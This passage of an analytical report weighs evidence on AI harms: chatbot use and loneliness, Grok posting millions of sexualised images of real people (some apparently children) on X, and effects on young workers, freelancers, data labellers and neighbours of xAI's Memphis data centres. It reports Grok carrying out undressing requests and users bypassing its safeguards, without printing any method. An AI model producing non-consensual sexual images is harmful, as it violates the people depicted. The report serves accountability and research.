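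Surveys that question the same people twice can at least show what came first. Hedrih (2026) reports a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries, which found that loneliness may lead people to chatbots and that using them may make loneliness worse. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users spent less time with other people. But only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The researchers corrected statistically for the dropouts, which helps only if the correction's assumptions about them are right.

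The risk may also be concentrated among people with few social ties. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes lower well-being among those who sought emotional support from AI companions. Something else, such as a bereavement, could have caused both the use and the lower well-being.

### What the randomised trials found

A randomised trial deals with that problem by assigning people to groups at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike. In the best-known one, Fang, Liu and colleagues worked with OpenAI and had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, one for each combination of three formats (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and three kinds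 of topic (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

The most widely quoted result is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But usage time was not randomly assigned, so lonelier people may have talked for longer. The researchers adjusted for loneliness at the start, but could not adjust for events during the month that made people lonelier. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample, but the study had no chatbot-free group, so the drop could reflect the season.

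The comparisons between assigned groups are more reliable, and the differences were small. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, people assigned personal topics finished about 0.03 points higher than those assigned open-ended ones, but they were slightly less dependent on the chatbot. However, these estimates adjust for time spent, which itself depended on the assigned format and topic, and adjusting for it can distort a randomised comparison.

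Shi and colleagues also report that, among people in the same trial who were assigned personal topics, the preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3 percent and the preference for an AI rose by 11.6 percent. Neither preference changed much among those assigned non-personal topics. This is fair evidence that the conversations changed what people said they wanted, but the researchers did not check whether participants later confided less in friends.

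Some OpenAI staff considered the trial too small and not rigorously designed, according to the part of the New York Times investigation that the MIT Media Lab reproduces. The company set aside a suggestion to remind people to take a break during very long sessions, and adopted it only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. The staff's criticism of the design was reasonable, but a break reminder is such a small change that even weak evidence is enough to justify it.

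*Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) notes how little research compares using a chatbot with not using one. Several trials now include some such comparison:

| Participants | Length | Comparison | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,365 French adults | 28 days | Carrying on as normal | Rose in the chatbot group |
| 296 first-year students | 2 weeks | A one-sentence daily journal, or texting another student | Chatbot no better than the journal; only texting a student reduced it |
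| 183 people | 21 days | Word games | No overall effect |

The French trial, which Fortune (2026) reported, is by far the largest. Its chatbot group had personal conversations while its comparison group had no task, so the rise in loneliness could come from spending a month dwelling on personal matters rather than from the chatbot. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes the student trial, which partly addresses this by including a journal but was much smaller. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises the word-game trial, which also found that the games were more habit-forming than the AI companion.

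The most detailed evidence on attachment comes from the UK. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a model's internal workings to make it warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal. They assigned 2,028 adults to talk to versions of it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The warmer versions had no discernible effect on emotional health or on loneliness and social connection. But their users were 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and keener to seek AI companionship in future.

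Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern familiar from addiction. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed this pattern. They call this figure a "number needed to harm", but the pattern, which is based on ratings over four weeks, is an early sign of possible dependence, not an injury.

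None of these trials could have detected an effect on suicide. At the rate of 14 per 100,000 a year, about 0.13 suicides would be expected among the 12,365 people in the French trial over 28 days. Even if the chatbot had multiplied the risk several times, there would probably have been none. Average scores can also hide rare but severe harm, because one person's breakdown barely changes the mean of a thousand people's scores.

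### Chatbots built for therapy

Trials of purpose-built therapy chatbots more often find benefit. The leading trial of a generative one, by Heinz and colleagues, included 210 patients, with treatment lasting a month, according to *The Digital Mirror*. Symptoms of depression and anxiety fell more among patients who used the chatbot than among those on a waiting list. This comparison favors the chatbot, because people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing.

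Pooled results are more modest. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined ten studies of depression and found an improvement of 0.40 standard deviations, which would put the average user ahead of about 66 percent of the comparison group. It found no significant effect on anxiety across eight studies. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* includes an earlier analysis of 18 trials, which found smaller benefits for depression (0.26) and anxiety (0.19). Those trials date from 2016 to 2024, so some tested much simpler software than today's chatbots.

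This is good evidence that a chatbot can help some people with depression. It doesn't apply to a general-purpose product, which has no treatment plan and which people can use for hours at night. A chatbot that helps users on average can also still seriously harm a few of them, as many medicines do.

### What would settle the question

Researchers need to know what chatbots wrote to people and what happened to those people afterwards. Companies have the conversations, while hospitals and death registries have records of the outcomes. A trusted third party could match the two without showing medical records to the company or chats to the hospital. Researchers could then compare users who received poor replies in a crisis with users who wrote similar messages and received good ones.

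They would also need comparison groups of people who don't use chatbots. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) matched Reddit users who took up AI companions with similar users who did not, and compared how each group's public posts changed over time. The effects were mixed. Posts are a crude measure of health, but the same method would work with hospital records. Trials can include a no-chatbot group too. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomised 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessment only. This design would be far more informative with thousands of participants.

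Changes to the products may offer the best opportunity to test whether chatbots injure people. In OpenAI's tests, for instance, ChatGPT's bad responses became much rarer between July and October 2025. If those responses had been injuring many people, hospital visits for self-harm should have fallen among ChatGPT users relative to similar non-users. But school terms, news coverage and other products changed in the same months, and could have affected the visits too. A company could avoid this problem by giving a new safeguard to a random half of accounts a few weeks before the rest.

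The trial would need a large number of users. With 10 million ordinary users in each half and a delay of a full year, researchers would expect about 1,400 deaths in each half and have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 11 percent. With a four-week delay, the difference would have to be about 38 percent for them to have the same chance of detecting it. They could improve their chances by studying emergency visits for self-harm, which are much more common than deaths, and by concentrating on accounts that had already shown signs of a crisis. Companies often release changes gradually anyway, so choosing the first accounts at random would not have to delay the safeguard for anyone.

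## How were Grok's sexualised images of real people counted, and what followed?

A sexual deepfake is a realistic fake image or video that sexualises a real person. It harms people more directly than a chatbot's bad advice, because nobody has to act on it first. A woman loses control over her image as soon as someone posts a fake picture of her in underwear. In the largest known case, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted about 1.8 to 3 million sexualised images on the social network X in less than two weeks around New Year 2026. The figure depends on who counted and what they treated as sexual. Nobody has established how many of the images showed a real person who had not agreed to them. Eleven months later, the UK and EU regulators that opened investigations have not decided.

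### Eleven days on X

Grok has a public account on X, and users can give it instructions by mentioning it in a reply. On 29 December 2025, X added a feature that let them edit images this way, including photographs that other people had posted. Grok posted the edited images publicly. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) gives "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes" as typical requests.

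Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) compared the nine days before that post with the nine days that began with it. Grok's output rose from 311,762 images to more than 4.4 million. Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that by 3 January Grok's account had posted an admission of "lapses in safeguards". A chatbot wrote that admission, so it is weak evidence of what the company knew.

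On 8 January, X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images but still let those users undress people in images. On 14 January, it said it would stop everyone from asking the account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. After that, according to Conger and colleagues, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make such images in private.

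In June the magazine Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and a US politician still accessible on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to bypassing the restrictions were also circulating openly.

Sexual deepfakes already existed, mostly on specialist sites. Conger and colleagues cite research showing that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for them, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.

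### Three samples and three definitions

No outsider looked at all the images. Three groups took samples and used AI models to classify them:

| Who counted | Images examined | What they counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% | About 3 million |
| New York Times | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | At least 1.8 million |
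| AI Forensics | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% | None given |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, the campaign group that tested ChatGPT with invented teenagers, took a random sample from about 4.6 million Grok images and classified 12,995 of those sampled as sexualised. It counted an image if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the group's figures.

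The Times used one model to find images of women and another to classify those images as sexual or not, and its reporters checked a selection by hand. It then applied the resulting share of sexual images of women to all 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January.

AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates algorithms, published the earliest of the three counts, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026). Bouchaud used a Google model to record whether each image showed a person and, if so, the person's apparent age and sex and whether they wore very little. Bouchaud also checked 100 images by hand and found similar proportions. With a sample that small, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the check could detect large errors in the model's proportions but not small ones.

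### Why 3 million and 1.8 million can both be right

The Center's 65 percent is based on a sample of 20,000 images, so its sampling error is less than one percentage point either way. The difference between the two totals must therefore come from what each group counted.

The longer period explains little of the difference. If the Center's 65 percent applied to the Times's 4.4 million images, the total would still be almost 2.9 million. Leaving out men explains more. In Bouchaud's sample, 81 percent of the images of people in minimal attire showed someone who appeared to be a woman. Applying that proportion would reduce the total to about 2.3 million.

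The remaining half a million is probably due to stricter classification by the Times, which called its estimate conservative. The Center's definition covers any picture of a person in swimwear, including the one Musk posted of himself.

Bouchaud's results support this explanation. Women in minimal attire made up about 43 percent of that sample (81 percent of 53 percent), close to the Times's 41 percent. The agreement is reassuring because the two groups used different models and studied mostly different days. However, the mix of images could have been different on days with so many more requests.

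Other published figures differ because they measure different things. The independent researcher Genevieve Oh watched Grok's account for 24 hours in early January and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour. Her figure appears in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026), which announced a letter to the company from 35 attorneys general. The Center's total works out at about 11,400 an hour, or 190 a minute. Copyleaks, a company that sells software for detecting AI content, estimated one a minute, but as Indicator explains, it counted only images it considered non-consensual among those it observed on 31 December.

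All these figures count images, and one person can appear in hundreds of them. They also leave out images that people made in Grok's app but did not post. According to Indicator, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse material, reported that someone had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

### The 101 images of children

The most serious estimate, for sexualised images that appeared to show children, is based on the fewest cases. The Center found 101 such images in its sample, which scales up to 23,338 across 4.6 million images.

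Sampling error matters much more for the estimate of sexualised images of children. Finding 101 of them in a sample of 20,000 images is compatible with a true rate of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 percent, or about 19,000 to 28,000 images in total. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* converted the estimate into one image of a child every 41 seconds. With sampling error included, the interval could be anywhere from 34 to 50 seconds.

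Classification errors could matter even more, because when a harm is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases. If the AI model wrongly flagged just 0.5 percent of the other images, it would produce about 100 false alarms, enough to account for the whole count. People at the Center therefore checked the flagged images by hand.

Checking the flagged images by hand removes false alarms but can't find images the model missed. If the model flagged only half of the relevant images, the true total would be about twice the count. The checkers also had to judge age from altered pictures, and could mistake an 18-year-old for a 16-year-old.

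Bouchaud's sample shows how much the estimate depends on the method. The Google model classified people in about 2 percent of the images, or some 400, as 18 or younger. Among these, Bouchaud found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young. That is 0.15 percent of the sample, or the equivalent of about 7,000 images out of 4.6 million. Bouchaud used a narrower definition and a sample that ended on 1 January, so this doesn't refute the Center's estimate. But the gap between 7,000 and the Center's 23,000 is far larger than the sampling error would suggest.

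Some later accounts present the estimate as more certain than it is. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. The Center's figure is a central estimate, not a minimum, and its definition, which includes children in swimwear, is broader than many legal definitions. Even so, the hand-checked images are strong evidence that Grok sexualised children repeatedly and in public.

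### An earlier audit of training data

Investigators can sometimes avoid judging age by looking for images that the authorities have already identified. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory used this method on LAION-5B, a public list of links to more than five billion captioned images. Developers had used it to train image generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion.

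Thiel began with the entries that LAION's software had rated as likely unsafe. He compared them with known abuse images using PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that reduces each picture to a digital fingerprint, and then searched for images similar to the matches. He found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher, because many links no longer worked and fingerprinting can find only pictures that someone has already reported. LAION withdrew the collection and published a cleaned version in August 2024.

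This method has limited use for counting Grok's images. A newly generated picture has no match in a database of known ones, so someone has to judge what it shows. The method also requires access to the training data. Vergnolle notes accusations that xAI trained Grok on child abuse material, but xAI has not released a dataset that an outsider could check the way Thiel checked LAION-5B.

### Who asked, and who had agreed?

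The Center saw neither the prompts nor the original photographs, so it couldn't tell whether an image was an edited photograph of a real woman or a picture of an invented one, or whether a user had asked for an image of themselves or of a stranger. Particle's *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that the Center did not assess whether anyone had consented. The 3 million figure is therefore an estimate of sexualised images, only an unknown share of which are sexual deepfakes.

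Requests provide better evidence about consent. Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, at least a quarter of which asked for an image. Common words in the image requests included "her", "remove" and "bikini". In 97.5 percent of replies that mentioned Grok, the person replying was not the author of the original post. This figure also includes people who asked Grok questions about someone's post, so it doesn't measure the share of images made without consent.

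Bouchaud describes teenagers who posted pictures of themselves and asked Grok for harmless edits, such as being shown as a ballerina. Other users then asked Grok to put them in a bikini or a sexual pose, and it did. Under one of these posts, a request was also made for an SS uniform, a kind of humiliation that a count limited to sexualised images leaves out.

Nana Nwachukwu, a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin, examined a smaller sample of several hundred posts. The Guardian reported in January 2026 that nearly three quarters of them were requests for Grok to remove or add clothing in pictures of real women or minors without their consent. Nwachukwu read the requests, so this is more direct evidence of intent than any of the image counts. But the share can't be applied to 4.6 million images unless the posts were a random sample of all requests.

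A better estimate would start with a random sample of images and trace each one to the request and the original photograph. Researchers could then check whether the person pictured made the request and, where possible, contact those who did not. They would need X's help because users delete posts and accounts, but Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that the platform has blocked research on such images.

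### What the people depicted lost

Most of the people depicted were probably not famous. Public figures appeared in 6 percent of the images in Bouchaud's sample, and Conger and colleagues found that some of the women seemed to be ordinary users of X. On 5 January one woman told Grok to delete a sexualised picture of her, writing that she had not given permission. Samantha Smith, a journalist, told the BBC that she felt dehumanised. She said that the body in the picture was not hers, but that it felt as violating as if someone had posted a real picture of her.

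Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in January 2026. She alleges that Grok sexualised a photograph of her taken when she was 14, and that X stopped her account from earning money after she complained. The second allegation, if proven, would mean she lost income as well as control over her image. Other people depicted have brought a class action, which CyberScoop reports involves at least 100 individuals.

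Surveys show how common such experiences were before Grok's editing feature. Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries for a 2024 paper, and 2.2 percent said they had been victims of deepfake pornography. Thorn, a US child-safety organisation, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for a 2025 report, and about one in 17 said someone had made a deepfake nude of them. Both figures are self-reported, and many people never find out that such a picture exists.

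Most evidence of health effects comes from research on real photographs. In Ruvalcaba and Eaton's survey of about 3,000 US adults, published in 2020, women who said someone had shared a sexual image of them without consent reported worse psychological well-being and more physical symptoms than other women. A survey taken at one time can't show that sharing the images caused the difference. It is reasonable to expect similar distress from a convincing fake, and Smith's account fits that, but nobody has followed a representative group of the people Grok depicted.

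### The investigations in Britain and the EU

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened its case on 12 January 2026. It is examining whether X broke its duties under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps to keep people from encountering it. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

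According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom determined on 3 February that the Act gave it no jurisdiction over xAI in this investigation. Ofcom can therefore examine how X handled the pictures that spread there, but not pictures that users made in Grok's separate app and kept private. In February and March, Ofcom ran its own audit of X and Grok on X, using accounts and devices that its researchers controlled.

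Ofcom then narrowed the case on 14 October. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that some accounts without an age check could reach pornography on X in certain circumstances, a problem not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed the problem, and Ofcom dropped the part of the case about duties that specifically protect children, without making a finding on it. Ofcom is still investigating how X handles illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material. It has not yet issued a provisional decision, but plans another update before the end of 2026.

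The European Commission opened its own investigation in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* (2026) reports that the Commission is also examining X's use of Grok to recommend posts. The case was still pending in early December.

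Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports under the Act and found that none of them mentioned or assessed Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Their discussion of protecting minors was mostly about checking users' ages and controlling minors' access to X. Those measures do little for a child whose photograph someone else alters, since the child may not have an account.

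Vergnolle argues that Grok, which comes in three variants, is either part of X or a related system that X had to assess. She therefore rejects the argument X could make that Grok is a separate service, though the Commission has not yet ruled on her interpretation. Grok launched in 2023, long before users could edit photographs with it, so X would also have a weak case if it argued that the editing feature arrived too late for the reports. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, the Commission also suspects that X failed to assess the risks properly before it introduced the image features in Europe.

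Two data protection regulators, Ireland's Data Protection Commission and the UK's Information Commissioner, are asking whether the companies had a lawful basis for processing people's photographs and had built in adequate safeguards. They can answer that without deciding whether a bikini picture is sexual, so the dispute over definitions matters less in these cases.

### The lawsuits in the United States and Britain

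Virginia and Oregon sued under consumer protection law on 23 November 2026. The defendants include X and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which now owns the business that makes Grok. Virginia claims that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature" for a product that lagged behind its rivals (OPB, 2026, *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers*). It is seeking up to $2,500 per violation (Blair and Lewis, 2026, *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes*). Oregon also wants the company to give up its profits from the tool (Nanguneri, 2026, *Oregon sues Musk company over tool on X*).

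The company said that users had deliberately broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that it had promptly tightened its protections (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). The circumvention guides that circulated later support part of this account. But it fits the first days poorly, because the requests in Bouchaud's sample were plain instructions in public replies and Grok carried them out.

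In these cases, the states accuse the companies of misleading consumers about safety, so they mainly need evidence of what the companies promised and what they knew. A count of millions of images helps to show that the safeguards failed, but internal records would be better evidence of deception. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

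Others had sued earlier. Baltimore filed a complaint in March under its own consumer protection ordinance, seeking penalties and a court order. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the British MP Jess Asato, whom Grok had depicted in sexualised images, asked the court in July to make xAI build permanent safeguards. Her claim is about what Grok does to the people in the pictures, unlike the US consumer cases, which concern what the companies told their users. Clubic reports that SpaceX estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in a stock market filing.

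### The EU ban on nudification apps

Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude or sexual images of real people. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's notice *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). Legislators added the ban to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, through an amendment that took effect in July.

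Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the Digital Services Act against X. Her argument is strong for images that spread on a large platform, since X already had a duty to assess and reduce that risk, but weaker for separate apps and websites. Ofcom's case shows that a law written for platforms can fail to cover the company that makes the tool, whereas the AI Act applies to AI systems whether or not they belong to a social network.

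It is too early to tell whether the ban works. Researchers could repeat the January counts with the same definitions to see whether sexualised images on X have become rarer. Regulators would have to test the apps themselves or obtain the companies' records to find out what people still make in private.

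## What harms to incomes, workers and neighbours do tests of outputs miss?

An auditor could ask a chatbot for 10,000 pieces of advertising copy, find nothing wrong with any of them, and never learn that a copywriter had lost her main client to it. Better prompts wouldn't reveal this harm, which happened because the chatbot's answers are good. A test of outputs also misses harm to the worker who labelled violent material before the product existed and to the family living beside the gas turbines that power it. It can show that a cloned voice is convincing, but not that a criminal used one to empty somebody's bank account.

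Evidence of these harms comes from payroll and freelance-platform data, workers' testimony and medical assessments, air and water monitoring, and crime statistics. Young Americans in jobs that AI can do have fallen well behind their peers, though economists dispute the cause. Doctors have diagnosed serious trauma in people who review violent content for a living. The evidence of pollution around xAI's data centres near Memphis is much better than the evidence of illness. Official figures only partly separate fraud that uses AI from fraud that uses older methods.

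### Fewer first jobs in exposed occupations

Economists call an occupation "exposed" when a language model could greatly speed up many of its tasks, as in customer service or software development. This differs from safety engineering, where exposure means contact with a hazard. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month.

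From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the rest. For every 100 young workers in the exposed occupations at the start, there were about 89 at the end. There would have been about 110 if employment had grown as fast there as in the other occupations. That is a shortfall of 19 percent (89/110 = 0.81), up from 15 percent in July 2025.

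Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew about 6 percent. The shortfall comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. That makes the harm hard for its victims to see, because a graduate who gets no interview can't know that the same employer would have hired her in 2021.

### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. More and less exposed occupations had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap also shrinks when the researchers control for the education an occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. But higher interest rates don't obviously explain why the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, or why the declines occur mainly in occupations where people use AI to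 replace human work rather than to assist it.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same gap in government data and in earlier downturns. Their main comparison covers private employers in 21 states, from the year before ChatGPT's release to the end of 2025:

| Age | Exposed industries | Other industries | Exposed relative to other |
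|---|---|---|---|
| 22–24 | −13% | +9% | −20% |
| 35–44 | +2% | +7% | −5% |

Both age groups lost ground in exposed industries, but employment of young workers fell about 16 percent relative to that of older workers (0.80/0.95 = 0.84). The same calculation gives about 15 percent for the 2001 recession and 18 percent for that of 2008–09, including their aftermaths, and both predate generative AI. Employment in exposed industries fell for both age groups in those periods, whereas this time it largely held up for older workers. That would fit a technology that replaces beginners, but the estimate for older workers is imprecise. In a separate household survey, the gap was about 12 percent by one method and only 2 percent, indistinguishable from zero, by another. Meng and Chen conclude that researchers can't use such data to attribute the decline to generative AI.

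A more direct test compares employers that use AI with employers that don't. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) did this in Denmark by linking a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official employment records. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, chatbot users' earnings and hours had changed no differently from non-users', and the estimates rule out average effects above 2 percent. Young Danes in exposed jobs had fallen behind too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

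By contrast, a US study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that firms adopting AI reduced junior employment relative to senior employment, mainly by hiring fewer juniors (summarised in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, 2026). They inferred adoption from the AI skills mentioned in job adverts, but Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that adverts reveal which firms use the tools.

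The Danish design compares AI users with non-users, so it would miss two effects on hiring. A firm without AI may stop hiring because it has lost business to a rival that uses AI, or because it expects to automate soon.

The Danish records also stop in December 2024, before AI agents could do long software tasks. For the period since, Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, measured how closely each US public company's share price moved with weekly use of AI agents. A company one standard deviation more exposed by this measure had 2.11 percent lower growth in job adverts over the next six months. After the release of Claude Code 2.0, Anthropic's programming agent, the difference was 4.73 percent. The difference was concentrated in non-senior jobs. However, share prices can move with AI use for other reasons, and job adverts don't measure actual hiring.

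The decline in young people's share of jobs exposed to AI is fairly well established in the US. AI is a plausible partial cause, but researchers have not yet separated its effect from that of an ordinary hiring slump. To do that, they would need records showing how each employer used AI before it decided whether to recruit, matched to records of the people it then hired, replaced or let go.

### The 1.5 million missing office jobs

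US white-collar employment is 1.5 million below what pre-pandemic growth would predict, according to *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, as reported by Irwin and Brown (2026) in *1m+ missing jobs*. The Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research organisation, and the non-profit RAISE US published this estimate, the largest in the debate, in November 2026. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

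The 1.5 million figure is the gap between about 31.9 million actual jobs and the 33.4 million projected from the 2005–2019 trend. Lowering that projection by only 1 percent would remove more than a fifth of the gap. The calculation has no comparison group, and the researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed.

Their figures on entry-level job adverts are more closely tied to AI. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of adverts in industries that use AI widely was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average, while the share across the whole economy barely changed.

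RAISE US, a retraining charity, gains from evidence that workers need help. It is starting with more than $500 million for retraining and related programmes. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among the charity's main partners, which have less reason to want AI blamed.

### Freelancers: a skilled worker's reputation counts for less

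Freelance platforms record each contract, so researchers can see changes in demand sooner than in ordinary employment. An early study by Hui and colleagues, from 2024, compared Upwork freelancers in occupations exposed to new AI tools with those in less affected occupations. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* reports that the exposed group had 2 percent fewer contracts and 5 percent lower earnings, with experienced freelancers suffering most.

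In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to March 2026 and used their profiles and prices to predict how many contracts each would get. After ChatGPT's release, skills, education and reputation became 7.8 percent less important to the prediction in the categories most exposed to AI, relative to unexposed ones. Price became 1.1 percent more important, and demand moved towards cheaper workers. A freelancer with years of good reviews could therefore lose clients even if the total amount of work stayed the same.

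These percentages describe what predicts a contract and don't measure how much income anyone lost. The sample also leaves out people who closed their accounts before March 2026, some of whom may have left because they could no longer find enough work.

Other freelancers have gained. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, reports larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. Both companies have a commercial interest in that finding, and the people who get those projects may not be the ones who lost their old work.

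Surveys can identify individuals who have lost work or income, which statistical comparisons can't. The Association of Illustrators, a UK trade body, surveyed 549 illustrators in 2026. *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper 新京报, reports that 46 percent said they had lost work because a client chose generative AI, up from 32 percent in 2025. Nearly a quarter of those who could estimate their losses put them at £10,000 or more in a year.

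Illustrators often know why a regular client left, so their testimony deserves weight. But the 46 percent is not a reliable estimate for all UK illustrators, because those who had lost work may have been keener to respond. The association also blames the weak economy and long-term cuts to creative budgets.

### The people who label violent content

Data workers label the examples from which AI systems learn, and some review disturbing material. According to Marsh, some of the labellers in Kenya mentioned earlier had moved there for jobs advertised as call-centre work. They earned $2 an hour at most, but Time magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI's contracts with the outsourcing company, Sama, set a rate of $12.50 an hour. An auditor would need contracts and payslips to find that difference.

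The best-known medical evidence concerns people who did similar work on social media. Former Facebook moderators who worked for Sama in Nairobi are suing Meta and its contractors. In December 2024 the Guardian reported that a Kenyan psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of them. The diagnoses are strong evidence of illness, but they can't show how common the disorder is among all moderators, because the psychiatrist assessed people who were already suing and used no comparison group.

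In a 2024 survey by Ruth Spence and colleagues, moderators who saw distressing content more frequently also reported more psychological distress. People who are already distressed may remember more of what they saw, but the pattern is consistent with the material causing harm.

Courts have begun to hear such claims. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a case brought by US moderators, and in September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that Meta could face trial there. Workers on generative AI have also sought redress. Four Kenyans who had worked on ChatGPT's filters petitioned their parliament for an investigation in 2023, and US contractors sued the data company Scale AI in January 2025 over psychological harm from disturbing prompts.

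Workers have also run their own research. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, which published its first results in 2024, data workers in several countries chose the questions and interviewed colleagues, with support from academics including the sociologist Milagros Miceli. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, who had moderated content in Nairobi, described trauma and drug dependence among fellow moderators. Workers bound by confidentiality agreements may tell a former colleague things they would keep from an outside auditor. An auditor can't calculate a rate of illness from such interviews, but can learn which conditions to look for in the records.

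A developer can score better on tests for harmful text by paying people to read and label more of it. An auditor who saw only the model's outputs would record the improvement but miss the harm this work can do to the people doing it. Marsh accepts that filtering protects users but argues that this can't justify exploiting the workers who make it possible.

### The turbines that power xAI's data centres

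For a data centre's neighbours, the hazard is what the site emits, exposure is what reaches the air they breathe, and injury is any illness that follows. The evidence about xAI's Colossus data centres around Memphis, Tennessee, is strongest for the hazard, weaker for exposure and weakest for injury.

xAI opened its first Colossus data centre in south-west Memphis in 2024, near Boxtown, a historically Black neighbourhood. It brought in gas turbines because the grid could not supply enough power in time. The county health department treated turbines that stayed on a site for less than a year as exempt from permits. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal non-profit, photographed 35 turbines from the air, although xAI had applied to run only 15. Thermal images suggested that 33 were operating. That July the county issued a permit for 15.

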